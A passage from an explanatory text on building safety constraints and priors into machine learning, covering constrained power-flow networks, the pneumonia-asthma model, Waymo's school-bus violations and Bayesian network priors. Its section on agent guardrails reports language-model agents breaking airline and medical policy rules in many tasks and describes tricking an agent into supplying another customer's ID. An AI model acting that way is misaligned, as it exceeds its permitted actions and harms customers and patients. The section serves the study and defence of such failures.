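$$f + A^{+}\bigl[\max(0,\,b_l - Af) - \max(0,\,Af - b_u)\bigr]$$

where $A^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of the matrix $A$. In the two-generator example, a raw output of 70 and 33 megawatts becomes 75 and 25 in a single calculation. The formula needs rules that some output can satisfy together, and no more of them than there are outputs (an upper and a lower limit on the same quantity count as one). Adding a limit on generator A would already make three rules for two outputs. A grid with a limit on every generator and line would usually have far too many, and Min and Azizan didn't test HardNet on one.

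They did test it on steering a simulated vehicle around two obstacles.

| Method | Driving cost | Largest accumulated violation |
|---|---|---|
| No safety rule | 421.9 | 157.6 |
| Penalty | 480.1 | 6.9 |
| DC3 | 480.2 | 6.9 |
| HardNet | 518.9 | 0 |
| Conventional safe controller | 948.3 | 0 |

HardNet's cost was 8% higher than with a penalty, but it was the lowest of any method that kept to the rule. The rule includes a safety margin, so breaking it doesn't necessarily mean hitting an obstacle.

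For larger sets of rules, newer methods go back to repeated steps but take them more efficiently. *Πnet* (Grontas, Terpin and colleagues, 2025) alternates between satisfying the equations and satisfying the limits. Its final answer satisfies the equations exactly but the limits only approximately, with an error that shrinks with more steps. *T-SKM-Net* (2025) reports solving the DC problem for a 118-bus grid more than 25 times as fast as a conventional solver and about 10 times as fast as DC3, which broke some of the limits on that problem.

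The full AC problem is harder because its permitted region is curved, and there may be no quick way to find the nearest permitted point. *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (2025) compares two designs. Networks that predicted voltages ran 6,780 to 60,397 times as fast as a solver but left small mismatches between supply and demand. Networks that predicted generator settings and passed them to a standard power-flow program met demand exactly and ran 40 to 140 times as fast as the solver. Both designs slightly exceeded some operating limits on average. *Towards Generalization of Graph Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (2025) reports costs within 1% of the optimum and power mismatches of $10^{-4}$ to $10^{-2}$ units, or 0.01 to 1 megawatt if one unit is 100 megawatts, a common convention.

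Chen, Knueven and Jones (2026), in *A hard-constrained NN learning framework for rapidly restoring AC-OPF from DC-OPF*, train a network to correct the DC solution. During training, an optimiser finds a nearby solution that obeys every AC rule, and the network learns to approximate it. In use, the network can run without the slow optimiser, with only a power-flow program. On grids of 118 and 9,241 buses, the method was 40 times as fast as a conventional solver, with costs within 1% of the optimum and an average violation of about $10^{-4}$. The limits are therefore not strictly hard in use, despite the method's name. Violations this small may be harmless, since grids correct slight imbalances automatically, but the average does not show how large the worst violation is.

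Even an exact projection can enforce the wrong limits if its inputs are wrong, as when a storm takes out a power line and the constraint matrix still includes it. There may also be no permitted answer. In the earlier example, if generator A can produce at most 70 megawatts, the two generators can't supply 100 between them, so the designers need a separate plan, such as cutting off some customers.

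### The pneumonia model that got asthma wrong

In the 1990s, researchers trained models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. Caruana, Lou and colleagues describe this work in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015). A neural network was the most accurate model. Given one patient who died and one who survived, it ranked the one who died as higher risk 86% of the time, compared with 77% for logistic regression, a simpler method. But a third system, which learned readable rules from the same data, learned the rule that asthma lowers the risk of death.

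The pattern in the data was real because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and this treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that used the pattern to decide whom to send home would have withheld the care that kept these patients alive. The researchers chose logistic regression for use with patients because, although they could have corrected the asthma error in the neural network, they could not see what other errors of this kind it contained.

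A monotonicity constraint lets the predicted risk rise with a feature but never fall. Fink and colleagues recommend such rules for machines, where wear only increases, as a more flexible alternative to full equations. For asthma, the constraint would have a limited effect. Suppose 5 of 100 patients with asthma died and 99 of 900 without it, or 5% and 11%. If the model must not predict a lower risk for asthma, the best fit to these data is the same risk for both groups, $104/1000$ or 10.4%. The constraint removes the false benefit but doesn't add the danger that an asthma patient would face without intensive care, because the data contain few asthma patients who went without it. The model could also learn the same pattern from a related feature, such as an inhaler prescription.

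Caruana and colleagues instead used a model that adds up separate contributions from each feature and from some pairs of features. It also learned to treat asthma as lowering risk, but a doctor could see the asthma term on a graph and redraw it. Manual editing can restore the missing risk if someone knows roughly how large it is.

Both remedies work only if someone notices the problem first. Doctors know that asthma is dangerous for someone with pneumonia, so they spotted this error as soon as they saw the rule. If hospitals had also treated another group more intensively and nobody had checked that group, the model would have kept a similar error about it.

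### Measuring what a rule costs

Forbidding the asthma pattern would also have made the model look less accurate, since asthma patients in the records did die less often. Researchers often attribute such a loss of accuracy to the prior. Kriuk (2026) shows in *The Cost of a Physics Prior Is Bounded by the Ablation Gap* that the size of the loss can depend more on the model's other inputs than on the rule.

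The argument is short. A model that ignores temperature never lowers its prediction when temperature rises, so it automatically obeys the rule that predictions must not fall with temperature. The best rule-abiding model is therefore at least as good as the best model that ignores temperature altogether. If $P$ is the accuracy lost by imposing the rule and $\Delta$ is the accuracy lost by removing the feature, then

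$$0 \le P \le \Delta$$

This is true of the best possible models, but trained models can deviate slightly. It also applies only to rules that a model can satisfy by ignoring the feature. Keeping electricity supply equal to demand is not such a rule, because a grid model that ignores demand can't match it.

Kriuk tested rules about how fire severity depends on temperature, humidity, wind and rain, using 26,681 fire records from Eurasia and an accuracy score that runs from 0 to 1. When the model was also given each fire's latitude and longitude, the rules lowered the score by 0.047. Without the coordinates, the same rules lowered it by 0.347, about seven times as much. Location is a good stand-in for climate, so a model that has the coordinates barely needs the weather data and loses little accuracy when rules restrict how it uses them. A small drop in accuracy is therefore poor evidence that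 a rule is right. The test method also matters. When Kriuk tested the model on large regions held out of training, removing the weather features lowered the score by only 0.005, less than the experiment's margin of error of 0.022. A test of that kind could not have measured how much any rule about the weather reduces accuracy.

Kriuk suggests that a $P$ close to its maximum, $\Delta$, is evidence against the rule, but the pneumonia example shows that this inference can be wrong. With the invented figures above, the constraint makes the model ignore asthma completely, so $P$ equals $\Delta$, yet following the rule is safer when deciding whom to send home. The test data came from hospitals that already treated asthma as dangerous, so the data can't show the benefit of a model that does the same.

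### Waymo and stopped school buses

Every US state requires drivers to stop for a school bus that is letting children on or off with its red lights flashing, with some exceptions for divided roads. Waymo's robotaxis repeatedly failed to stop in 2025. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation that October after a Waymo car in Atlanta drove around a stopped bus while children were getting off. According to Waymo, the bus was partly blocking a driveway that the car was leaving, and the bus's lights and stop sign were not visible from there.

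The school district in Austin, Texas, then reported 19 illegal passes since the start of the school year. In one, a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. At least five happened in November, after Waymo told the district it had updated its software. In December 2025 Waymo filed a recall with NHTSA covering the software in 3,067 vehicles. The district reported more violations after the recall. In January 2026 the NTSB, which had investigated the Tempe crash, opened its own investigation.

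It is not publicly known how Waymo's software represents the rule, so it is unclear whether a stricter constraint would have helped. Any such constraint would have the form "if a stopped school bus has its red lights flashing, do not pass". Engineers can make the instruction absolute, but recognizing the condition depends on what the cameras can see and on a learned system that interprets the images. If that system misses the lights once in every thousand encounters, the car will pass the bus illegally about that often, however strict the rule is.

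A broader rule, such as stopping for every stationary school bus whatever its lights are doing, would depend less on perception. But the car would make many unnecessary stops and sometimes block traffic, and it would still have to recognise the bus.

### Checking an AI agent's actions against rules

Software agents avoid part of this problem because they act through tool calls, which are structured requests to other programs. If an airline's agent asks to cancel a ticket, ordinary code can check whether the passenger has already flown and, if so, refuse the request. A correct check makes the forbidden action impossible. In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, Hong, She and colleagues (2026) call such checks symbolic guardrails and distinguish them from safety training and from second models that monitor the first, both of which only make a forbidden action less likely.

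Hong and colleagues examined the written policies of three agent benchmarks, covering airline bookings, a car's voice assistant and medical records. Language models had generated most of the medical policy for the study. Code could enforce 93 of the 126 requirements (74%), and all but five of those 93 needed only simple checks. However, of the 80 safety benchmarks they reviewed, only seven clearly stated rules precisely enough to check.

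They then ran agents that had the rules in their instructions but no checks. Of the two models they tested, GPT-5 broke at least one enforceable rule in 20% of the airline tasks, and the older GPT-4o did so in 52%. On medical tasks designed to tempt the agent into breaking a rule, GPT-5 did so in up to 78% of cases. Later models would probably do better, but a hospital may not accept even a small chance of leaking its patient records. With the checks in place, the rate is zero by design, because the code rejects every call that breaks an enforceable rule. The experiment did not measure this.

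The checks didn't make the agents less useful. The share of tasks completed rose from 59% to 72% for the car assistant and from 68% to 70% for GPT-5 on airline bookings, though the second difference could easily be due to chance. Hong and colleagues suggest that the checks can help because a refused call returns an error message, so the agent can try something else instead of finishing with a wrong result.

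A check can still fail if its inputs are wrong. To confirm that a ticket belongs to the customer, the code compares the ticket's owner with a customer ID that the agent supplies. If someone tricks the agent into supplying another person's ID, the check passes and the wrong ticket is cancelled, unless a separate login check prevents this.

The remaining 26% of requirements concerned matters such as tone, invented facts and common sense. One airline rule forbids the agent to offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it, and deciding what counts as asking takes judgement. Hong and colleagues note that engineers could replace this rule with one that code can enforce, which blocks compensation until the customer replies with exactly the word "compensation". The new rule would deny compensation to a customer who wrote "I want my money back".

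## Prior distributions over the weights

Bayesian neural networks usually start from the same Gaussian prior as ordinary training with weight decay, but they average over the whole posterior instead of relying on the MAP estimate. In a set of experiments from 2021, this averaging often made predictions on unfamiliar inputs worse than those of the MAP estimate, although one might expect it to make the networks safer.

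### The Gaussian prior and weight decay

The usual prior treats each weight as an independent draw from a Gaussian (a bell curve) centred on zero, with variance $\alpha^2$:

$$p(w) \propto \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert w\rVert^2}{2\alpha^2}\right)$$

MAP training looks for the weights that maximise $p(D \mid w)\,p(w)$. Taking the logarithm and changing the sign turns this into minimising

$$-\log p(D \mid w) + \frac{\lVert w\rVert^2}{2\alpha^2}$$

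The left-hand term is the ordinary training loss. The other is weight decay with strength $\lambda = 1/(2\alpha^2)$, the form that Kobialka, Kolb and colleagues (2026) use in *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors*. With $\alpha = 1$, changing a weight from 0 to 2 adds 2 to the weight decay term, so the change lowers the total loss only if it makes the training data more than $e^2$, or about 7.4, times as likely.

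Few people have beliefs about any single weight in a network with millions of them. Arnstad, Rønneberg and Storvik explain in *Dirichlet Scale Mixture Priors for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) that researchers mostly choose a Gaussian prior because it is simple and easy to sample from. Researchers typically set $\alpha$ in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ for a layer of width $n$, which keeps a sum over $n$ inputs from growing with $n$. Such a prior contains almost no knowledge about the task, unlike priors that describe the function itself.

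### Approximating the posterior

Nobody can compute the exact posterior of a modern network, because that would mean integrating over millions of weights. *Bayesian Neural Networks* (2021) divides the practical methods into those that sample from the posterior and those that turn the problem into optimisation.

The most accurate sampling method in common use is Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC). It treats the weights as the position of a frictionless particle on a landscape whose height is $-\log p(w \mid D)$, so probable settings lie in the valleys. The algorithm gives the particle a random push, simulates its motion for a while, records where it ends up and repeats. It also rejects some moves to correct for simulation errors. Over a long enough run, the recorded positions form a sample from the posterior. In *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, Izmailov, Nicholson and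 colleagues (2021) typically used 10,000 steps per sample and 100 samples for a small network that classifies handwritten digits. Each step uses the whole training set, so this required a million passes over the data, compared with 100 for ordinary training of the same network.

Variational inference is much cheaper. It picks a simple family of distributions $q(w)$ and finds the member closest to the posterior, as measured by the KL divergence, a measure of how far one distribution departs from another. In practice this means maximising

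$$\mathbb{E}_{q}\left[\log p(D \mid w)\right] - \mathrm{KL}\left(q(w)\,\Vert\,p(w)\right)$$

which rewards a good fit to the data and penalises departures from the prior. The common mean-field version gives every weight its own mean and variance but ignores correlations between weights.

Other methods start from ordinary training. The Laplace approximation centres a Gaussian on the MAP estimate and makes it narrow in directions where the posterior falls off steeply. For large networks, engineers often apply the approximation only to the last layer. SWAG fits a Gaussian to the weights the network passes through late in training. Monte Carlo dropout switches off random neurons during both training and prediction, and measures uncertainty by the spread of the resulting predictions.

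A deep ensemble averages the predictions of several networks trained from different random starting weights. Each network is a MAP estimate, so the method does not sample from the posterior. But different starting weights often lead to quite different solutions, so many researchers regard an ensemble as a rough form of Bayesian averaging.

### Poor results on damaged images

CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, such as frogs and trucks. *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, applied HMC to a 20-layer network that classifies these photographs. On clean test images, the Bayesian network was over 5 percentage points more accurate than the MAP estimate. But on the most heavily pixelated images, which people could still recognise, its accuracy was 44%, compared with 69% for the MAP estimate.

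Izmailov and colleagues then looked for the cause with smaller networks, comparing HMC with a MAP network and an ensemble of ten. The Bayesian network beat even the ensemble on clean CIFAR-10 images, but it did worse than the single MAP network when any of several kinds of random noise was added. On handwritten digits with added brightness or fog, one version of the Bayesian network did no better than guessing, while the ensemble's accuracy stayed above 90%. When convolutional networks trained on handwritten digits were tested on photographed house numbers, the Bayesian ones were almost 20 percentage points less accurate than the others. One exception was a different collection of photographs of similar objects, on which the Bayesian network beat the MAP estimate, though not the ensemble.

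A less accurate network could still be safe if its probabilities reflected its uncertainty well. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the Bayesian network's probabilities were better on average than the MAP network's, but under heavy corruption they were much worse than the ensemble's. On heavily pixelated images, they were also worse than the MAP network's.

### Weights that the data leave free

The explanation starts with pixels that never change. Images of handwritten digits have black borders, so some pixels have intensity 0 in every training example. A neuron in the first layer computes

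$$z = \sum_i x_i w_i + b$$

and passes the result through a nonlinear function. If $x_k$ is always 0, the product $x_k w_k$ is also 0 for any weight $w_k$. The training data are then equally likely whatever $w_k$ is, and Bayes' rule leaves its distribution unchanged:

$$p(w_k \mid D) = p(w_k)$$

This holds whenever the prior treats $w_k$ as independent of the other weights. The MAP estimate instead sets the weight to its most probable value, which is zero. Gradient descent reaches zero because weight decay shrinks the weight a little at every step and the data contribute no gradient to offset this. Izmailov and colleagues found that training without weight decay was also fairly robust, because networks normally start with small weights.

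Suppose 100 pixels that were always black rise to an intensity of 0.5. With a prior variance of 1, they add noise to the neuron's input with variance $100 \times 0.5^2 \times 1 = 25$, or a standard deviation of 5. In the MAP network they add nothing, since all 100 weights are zero. Most of the digit experiments used a prior variance of 1/100, which would cut the standard deviation to 0.5. But a tighter prior also shrinks the weights on useful pixels, so the noise can still be large compared with the signal.

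Averaging over many sampled networks does not cancel this noise. A ReLU neuron outputs zero for any negative input, so if its input on the clean image would be $-1$, its output should be 0. With noise of standard deviation 5, some samples push the input far above zero while the rest give 0, so the average output is about 1.5. In a model that is linear in its weights, the positive and negative errors would cancel, so the average prediction would equal the MAP prediction and only the reported uncertainty would grow, as it should.

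Black pixels are a special case of a general problem. A linear model might take readings $x_1$ and $x_2$ from two thermometers that always agreed in training. The data determine the sum $w_1 + w_2$ but not the difference $w_1 - w_2$, which keeps its prior distribution. The MAP estimate sets the two weights equal. If one thermometer breaks, the MAP prediction depends on the average of the readings, while each sampled model also adds a random multiple of the difference between them. Izmailov and colleagues proved that the same thing happens in the first layer of a neural network for any fixed linear relationship among the inputs.

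They also checked this on trained networks. In directions where the digit images hardly varied, the sampled weights matched the prior almost exactly and the MAP weights were close to zero. Adding noise along the 50 least variable directions made the Bayesian network perform much worse but barely affected the MAP network. Along the 50 most variable directions, the two were about equally robust.

A convolutional network applies the same few weights across the whole image, so a black border alone does no harm. Only the relationships among pixels within each small patch matter. Shifting an image sideways leaves its patches intact, and Bayesian convolutional networks handled such shifts well. Random noise, however, breaks the relationships in every patch.

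In this failure, the prior includes a good network, the MAP estimate, but also many bad ones that fit the training data equally well. This differs from misspecification, where the prior excludes the truth. More data of the same kind would not remove the bad networks. The problem gets worse with very little data, because more relationships hold by chance. After training on 50 digits, the Bayesian network was 53.4% accurate and the MAP network 66.4%. With 1,000 digits, both reached about 90%.

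Free directions are common in modern networks, which have far more neurons than they need. Kobialka and colleagues took up to 10 million samples from the posteriors of such networks and found that individual weights came to resemble their prior as the networks grew. In a simple case, a network with $M$ hidden neurons learns a slope $\beta$ as a sum of products, $\beta = \sum_m w_{1,m} w_{2,m}$. Good data determine the sum, but when $M$ is large, each weight looks like a random draw from the prior. This variation is harmless here because it cancels in the output for every input, but it becomes dangerous when it cancels only for inputs like those in training.

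### Why cruder approximations escape

Ensembles avoid the problem because each member is a MAP estimate that ignores the black pixels. Dropout also avoids it because the network is still a MAP estimate, with some parts switched off. SWAG uses weights from late in training, when weight decay has already pushed those attached to the black pixels towards zero.

Mean-field variational inference escapes only in part. For a pixel that is always black, the optimal $q$ for its weight is the prior, because any other choice adds a penalty without improving the fit. But for two inputs that always agree, it cannot represent a well-known sum together with an unknown difference. Suppose the two thermometer weights have unit-variance priors, and the training data cut the variance of the prediction from 2 to 0.02 when both thermometers read 1. The exact posterior and the mean-field approximation then give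 these variances:

| Readings | Exact posterior | Mean-field |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 (familiar) | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| 1 and −1 (unfamiliar) | 2 | 0.04 |

Mean-field inference is therefore more stable when the thermometers give conflicting readings, but it is also far too confident. Odgers, Riegler and colleagues (2026) proved in *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance* that this pattern is general in linear regression with this kind of prior. On average, mean-field inference is too uncertain about inputs that resemble the training data and compensates by being too certain in other directions, which makes unfamiliar situations harder to detect.

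Izmailov and colleagues compared the three approaches on digits. The table shows the percentage of images that a fully connected network classified correctly.

| Test images | MAP | Mean-field | HMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 98.5 | 97.9 | 98.2 |
| Random noise | 70.6 | 62.5 | 43.2 |
| Motion blur | 86.7 | 82.2 | 82.1 |
| Added brightness | 50.6 | 68.9 | 22.3 |
| Added stripe | 34.1 | 47.7 | 34.8 |

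HMC did worst on three of the four kinds of damage, even though it came closest to the true posterior. Better inference does not help if the posterior gives bad predictions, which suggests that the prior should change.

### Priors that use the inputs

Heavier-tailed priors, which allow a few large weights, did not solve the problem. None of those that Izmailov and colleagues tried matched the MAP network on every kind of damage. They therefore designed a prior called EmpCov (for empirical covariance), which gives the first-layer weights a small variance in directions where the training inputs hardly vary:

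$$p(w^{(1)}) = \mathcal{N}(0,\ \alpha\Sigma + \epsilon I)$$

Here $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the training inputs, $\alpha$ sets the overall scale and $\epsilon$ is a small constant. In a direction where the inputs have variance $\sigma^2$, the prior variance is $\alpha\sigma^2 + \epsilon$. An always-black pixel has zero variance, so the prior variance of its weight is just $\epsilon$. With $\epsilon = 0.0001$, the 100 pixels in the earlier example would add noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 instead of 5. The prior uses the training inputs but not their labels.

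On noisy digits, EmpCov raised the accuracy of a convolutional Bayesian network from 32.7% to 58.3%. On CIFAR-10 it made the Bayesian network competitive with ensembles overall, though a MAP network still did better on images with altered contrast. EmpCov also did little for digits with added brightness or fog, which shift all the pixels in the same direction. Adding a constant $c$ to every pixel changes a filter's output by $c$ times the sum of its weights. A second prior that pulls this sum towards zero fixed most of that problem but did not help with random noise.

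EmpCov can also favour the wrong features. In one test, ten added pixels revealed the correct digit during training but not afterwards. Because these pixels varied a lot, EmpCov gave their weights a wide prior. The fully connected network's accuracy fell from 90.8% with the ordinary Gaussian prior to 87.0% with EmpCov.

A more basic limitation is that EmpCov assumes inputs that never varied in training do not matter. This is true of the black border around a digit, but not of a fire alarm that never went off while engineers were collecting the data. If the alarm later sounded, a MAP network would ignore it, and so would every member of an ensemble trained with weight decay, so the ensemble's agreement would be misleading. Networks sampled under the ordinary Gaussian prior would react to the alarm in random ways, but their disagreement could at least trigger a fallback. The alarm and the border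 cannot be distinguished from the statistics of the training inputs, so someone has to know what each input means.

*Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts* (Slavutsky and Blei, 2025) addresses the same situation by letting the prior depend on the new input as well as the training inputs. If a feature that was constant in training takes a new value, the range of plausible weights changes and the uncertainty can grow. The method was the most accurate of four in all six image tests, but the training sets already contained about 10% of the shifted kind of image, so the shifts were not entirely new. The method also learns about possible shifts from small random subsets of the training data, and these contain no variation in a feature that is constant throughout the training data.

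### Cold posteriors

Doubts about the Gaussian prior had already arisen from tests on ordinary, undamaged images. In *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?* (2020), careful sampling from the posterior gave consistently worse predictions than ordinary training. The predictions improved markedly when the researchers "cooled" the posterior by choosing a temperature $T$ below 1:

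$$p_T(w \mid D) \propto \bigl(p(D \mid w)\,p(w)\bigr)^{1/T}$$

Cooling concentrates the posterior around the MAP estimate. For a Gaussian posterior, it multiplies the variance by $T$, so $T = 0.01$ cuts the standard deviation to a tenth. If the prior and likelihood are right and the computation is exact, cooling should not improve predictions on average. The cold-posterior effect is therefore evidence that at least one of these conditions fails, but researchers disagree about which.

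One possible cause is data augmentation, the random flips and crops that engineers apply to training images. *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* attributes most of the effect to it. Averaging over altered copies of an image can weaken the evidence from its label, and cooling would make up for that. But augmentation probably doesn't explain the whole effect. Arnstad and colleagues cite earlier work in which the effect persisted without augmentation in some architectures. *Priors Matter* (2025) also found a clear link between lower temperatures and higher scores in Bayesian agents that learn simplified Atari games by trial and error.

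Adlam, Snoek and Smith (2020), in *Cold Posteriors and Aleatoric Uncertainty*, argue that the usual models greatly overestimate how many labels are wrong. People have carefully checked the labels in datasets like CIFAR-10, so labelling the same image again would reveal little. Suppose a two-class model assumes that 10% of labels are wrong. Each label then favours its class by 9 to 1. Cooling the likelihood, which means raising it to the power $1/T$ with $T < 1$, strengthens these odds. At $T = 1/2$ they become 81 to 1, equivalent to an error rate of 1.2%. On this account, cooling brings the model closer to what people believe about the data.

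Other researchers blame the prior. The weights of some trained networks have heavier tails than a Gaussian, so a heavy-tailed prior may describe them better. Arnstad and colleagues propose one that divides a total variance among the weights entering each neuron, so that a few can be large while most stay near zero. Networks with this prior matched the accuracy of those with other priors while using far fewer effective weights, and the advantage was clearest on fairly small datasets with correlated inputs. Kobialka and colleagues still recommend the plain Gaussian, partly because it preserves many of the symmetries in a network's weights.

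Coulson and Wells (2026), in *Minimaxity and Admissibility of Bayesian Neural Networks*, found a flaw in the Gaussian prior that bears more directly on worst cases. They consider estimating $p$ unknown numbers from one noisy measurement of each, with a noise variance of 1. Reporting the measurements unchanged gives an expected total squared error of $p$, whatever the true numbers are. An estimate based on a network with a fixed-scale Gaussian prior does worse than this for some true values, because the prior makes large numbers too improbable and pulls the estimates too far towards zero. Putting a suitable second prior on the scale of the network's output brings the worst case back to $p$ when there are at least five numbers. The result shows that a standard prior can have an avoidable weakness when the true values are extreme, but it concerns average squared error in a very simple problem,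 so it does not show how to prevent a rare disaster.

Odgers and colleagues add an explanation that does not require the prior or the likelihood to be wrong. Mean-field inference is too uncertain about familiar inputs, so cooling brings it closer to the exact posterior there. This explanation cannot account for the 2020 result, which came from sampling, but it may explain why cooling is so common in variational methods. Their proofs cover linear regression, and their evidence from neural networks is preliminary. In one comparison, a network with layers 512 neurons wide was much less certain around its training data than one with layers 16 neurons wide. *The Impact of Likelihood Tempering on the Limiting Predictive Moments* (2026) proves an extreme version of this effect for a simplified linear network. When the network is wide enough, the best variational approximation switches off every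 hidden neuron, and its predictions return to the prior.

This explanation matters for safety because it implies that cooling can correct the uncertainty on some inputs while worsening overconfidence on others. In the thermometer example, $T = 0.5$ reduces the mean-field variance from 0.04 to 0.02, which is right when the two readings agree. When they disagree, the correct variance is 2, so cooling takes a variance that was 50 times too small and makes it 100 times too small. Odgers and colleagues found the same conflict on real regression data, where familiar test points needed cooling and unfamiliar ones often needed a temperature above 1. Engineers who tune the temperature on ordinary validation data would not see this problem.

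Izmailov and colleagues also tested whether cooling improves performance on damaged images. At $T = 0.01$ it improved performance on images with random noise, as expected if cooling shrinks the random weights on unused inputs. But it worsened performance on some other kinds of damage and brought little improvement on average.

### Newer tests with larger networks

The experiments with HMC used small networks because HMC requires so much computation, and most methods in practical use are cruder. Sørensen, Richter and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Bayesian deep learning for robust biomedical time-series classification under distribution shift*, compared nine of these cruder methods under a natural distribution shift. They trained networks to recognise sleep stages from electrical recordings of ordinary mice, then tested them on mice with a different genetic make-up, recordings from other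 laboratories, and rats.

The table gives results for one of the two network designs and for Spindle, an older sleep-scoring program. The F1 score accounts for both missed and false detections and is averaged over sleep stages, and 100 is perfect. The last column shows how well each method's uncertainty separated unfamiliar recordings from familiar ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. MultiSWAG is an ensemble of SWAG approximations.

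| Method | F1, familiar mice | F1, shifted data | Detecting unfamiliar recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAP | 89.7 | 76.0 | 0.72 |
| Laplace, last layer | 89.7 | 76.0 | 0.72 |
| Mean-field | 90.5 | 79.6 | 0.71 |
| Deep ensemble | 91.7 | 82.1 | 0.81 |
| MultiSWAG | 91.9 | 82.5 | 0.83 |
| Spindle | 89.2 | 79.6 | 0.88 |

An ensemble of separately trained networks gave the largest gains in accuracy on shifted data, while the last-layer Laplace approximation changed nothing. With the other network design, the ensemble improved accuracy less, from 77.1 to 79.7. All the methods used the same Gaussian prior for a given design, so the differences came from how they approximated the posterior. Spindle has no distribution over its weights, yet it detected unfamiliar recordings best. None of the methods consistently improved on MAP at identifying moments where two human scorers disagreed.

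For large language models, researchers often restrict the Bayesian treatment to adapters, small sets of extra weights that engineers train while leaving the original model unchanged. *Bayesian-LoRA* (2026) compares training adapters in a Bayesian way from the start with adding a Laplace approximation after training. The Laplace approximation was better calibrated on questions like those in training. The fully Bayesian method was better calibrated on three of four more distant subjects, but its stated confidence still differed from its accuracy by about 11 percentage points in computer science, 13 in health and 17 in law. In engineering, the gap was 20 points, compared with 13 for Laplace.

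## Priors over functions

The concentration of carbon dioxide above Hawaii rises and falls once a year around a long upward trend. A scientist can state the seasonal part of this pattern in one equation, $f(x+1) = f(x)$, where $x$ is time in years. It is much harder to state as a distribution over a network's weights, because no single weight controls whether the output repeats.

A prior over a neural network's weights rarely amounts to a meaningful constraint on its output, as Alberts and Bilionis (2026) note in *Bayesian neural networks with interpretable priors from Mercer kernels*. For example, in a ReLU network with one input, doubling a hidden neuron's incoming weight and bias while halving its outgoing weight leaves the function unchanged, so the size of one weight means little on its own. The function consists of finitely many straight pieces, and the two outermost pieces continue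 forever, so it cannot be periodic unless it is constant. It can imitate a yearly cycle over 50 years, but that takes about a hundred bends in the right places, which requires many weights to match each other. The usual Gaussian prior treats the weights as independent, which makes such a match very unlikely.

### Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process is a prior directly over functions. It gives the outputs at any finite set of inputs a joint Gaussian distribution, and a formula known as the kernel sets the covariance between the outputs at each pair of inputs. The squared-exponential kernel is a common choice:

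$$k(x,x') = \sigma^2 \exp\left(-\frac{(x-x')^2}{2\ell^2}\right)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the prior standard deviation of the output, and the length-scale $\ell$ sets how quickly the function can change. With $\sigma = 1$, a prior mean of 0 and a single noise-free data point with the value 2, the posterior at an input whose correlation with the data point is $\rho$ has mean $2\rho$ and variance $1-\rho^2$.

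| Distance from the data point, in length-scales | Correlation | Posterior mean | Posterior standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 1.76 | 0.47 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 1.21 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.27 | 0.99 |
| 3 | 0.011 | 0.02 | 1.00 |

Three length-scales away, the correlation is $e^{-4.5}$, or 0.011, and the forecast has returned almost exactly to the prior. A safety engineer would want this behaviour from a model that has no relevant data.

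A different kernel gives different behaviour. The periodic kernel

$$k(x,x') = \exp\left(-\frac{2\sin^2(\pi(x-x')/p)}{\ell^2}\right)$$

gives a correlation of 1 to any two inputs that are a whole number of periods $p$ apart. With a period of one year, a noise-free measurement from January 2026 fixes the forecast for January 2126 with no uncertainty at all. Adding kernels together combines beliefs, for example a yearly cycle and a slow trend.

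The main drawback of Gaussian processes is their computation time, which in the basic method grows with the cube of the number of data points, so ten times as much data takes about a thousand times as long. Neural networks scale better to large datasets, so researchers have tried to give them the priors of Gaussian processes.

As the layers of a network with independent Gaussian weights get wider, its prior over functions approaches a Gaussian process. The kernel of that process depends on the activation function, the nonlinear step inside each neuron. In *Hi-fi functional priors by learning activations*, Sendera, Sorkhei and Kuśmierczyk (2025) choose a kernel first, then adjust the activation function and the variances of the weights until random networks resemble draws from the corresponding process. One wide hidden layer was enough for a close match, though they usually had to adjust the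 variances as well as the activation function.

Alberts and Bilionis leave the network as it is and change the distribution of its weights $\theta$:

$$p(\theta) \propto \exp\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}\langle u_\theta, S^{-1}u_\theta\rangle\right)$$

Here $u_\theta$ is the function the network computes, and $S$ is an operator built from the kernel. The exponent splits the function into basic patterns and divides each pattern's squared size by its variance under the Gaussian process. A pattern with a variance of 0.01 therefore receives 100 times the penalty of an equally large pattern with a variance of 1. The weights are no longer independent, because the penalty depends on the function they produce together.

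### FSP-Laplace

Cinquin, Pförtner and colleagues (2024) take a cheaper route in *FSP-Laplace*, which adds a Gaussian-process prior to the Laplace approximation. The engineer chooses a prior mean $\mu$ and a kernel, then trains the network to minimise

$$-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(y_i \mid f(x_i,w)) + \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert f(\cdot,w)-\mu\rVert_k^2$$

The right-hand term takes the place of weight decay. It is a squared norm that comes with the kernel, and it is large for functions that the kernel makes implausible. There is usually no exact formula for this norm, so the method estimates it at a set of inputs $C$ called context points:

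$$(f(C)-\mu(C))^\top K^{-1}(f(C)-\mu(C))$$

where $K$ is the matrix of covariances between the context points. Suppose there are two of them, with a prior mean of 0, a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.9. If the network outputs 1 at both, the penalty (half this quantity) is 0.53. If it outputs 1 and −1, the penalty is 10, or 19 times as much, because a smooth function would not change so sharply between them. The context points need no labels, and the method draws new ones at every training step.

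After training, the method replaces the network with a linear approximation around the trained weights $w^*$. The penalty is then a quadratic function of the weights, which makes it equivalent to a Gaussian prior over them. In the Laplace approximation, the inverse of the covariance is

$$\Lambda = J_C^\top K^{-1} J_C + \sum_{i=1}^{n} J_i^\top H_i J_i$$

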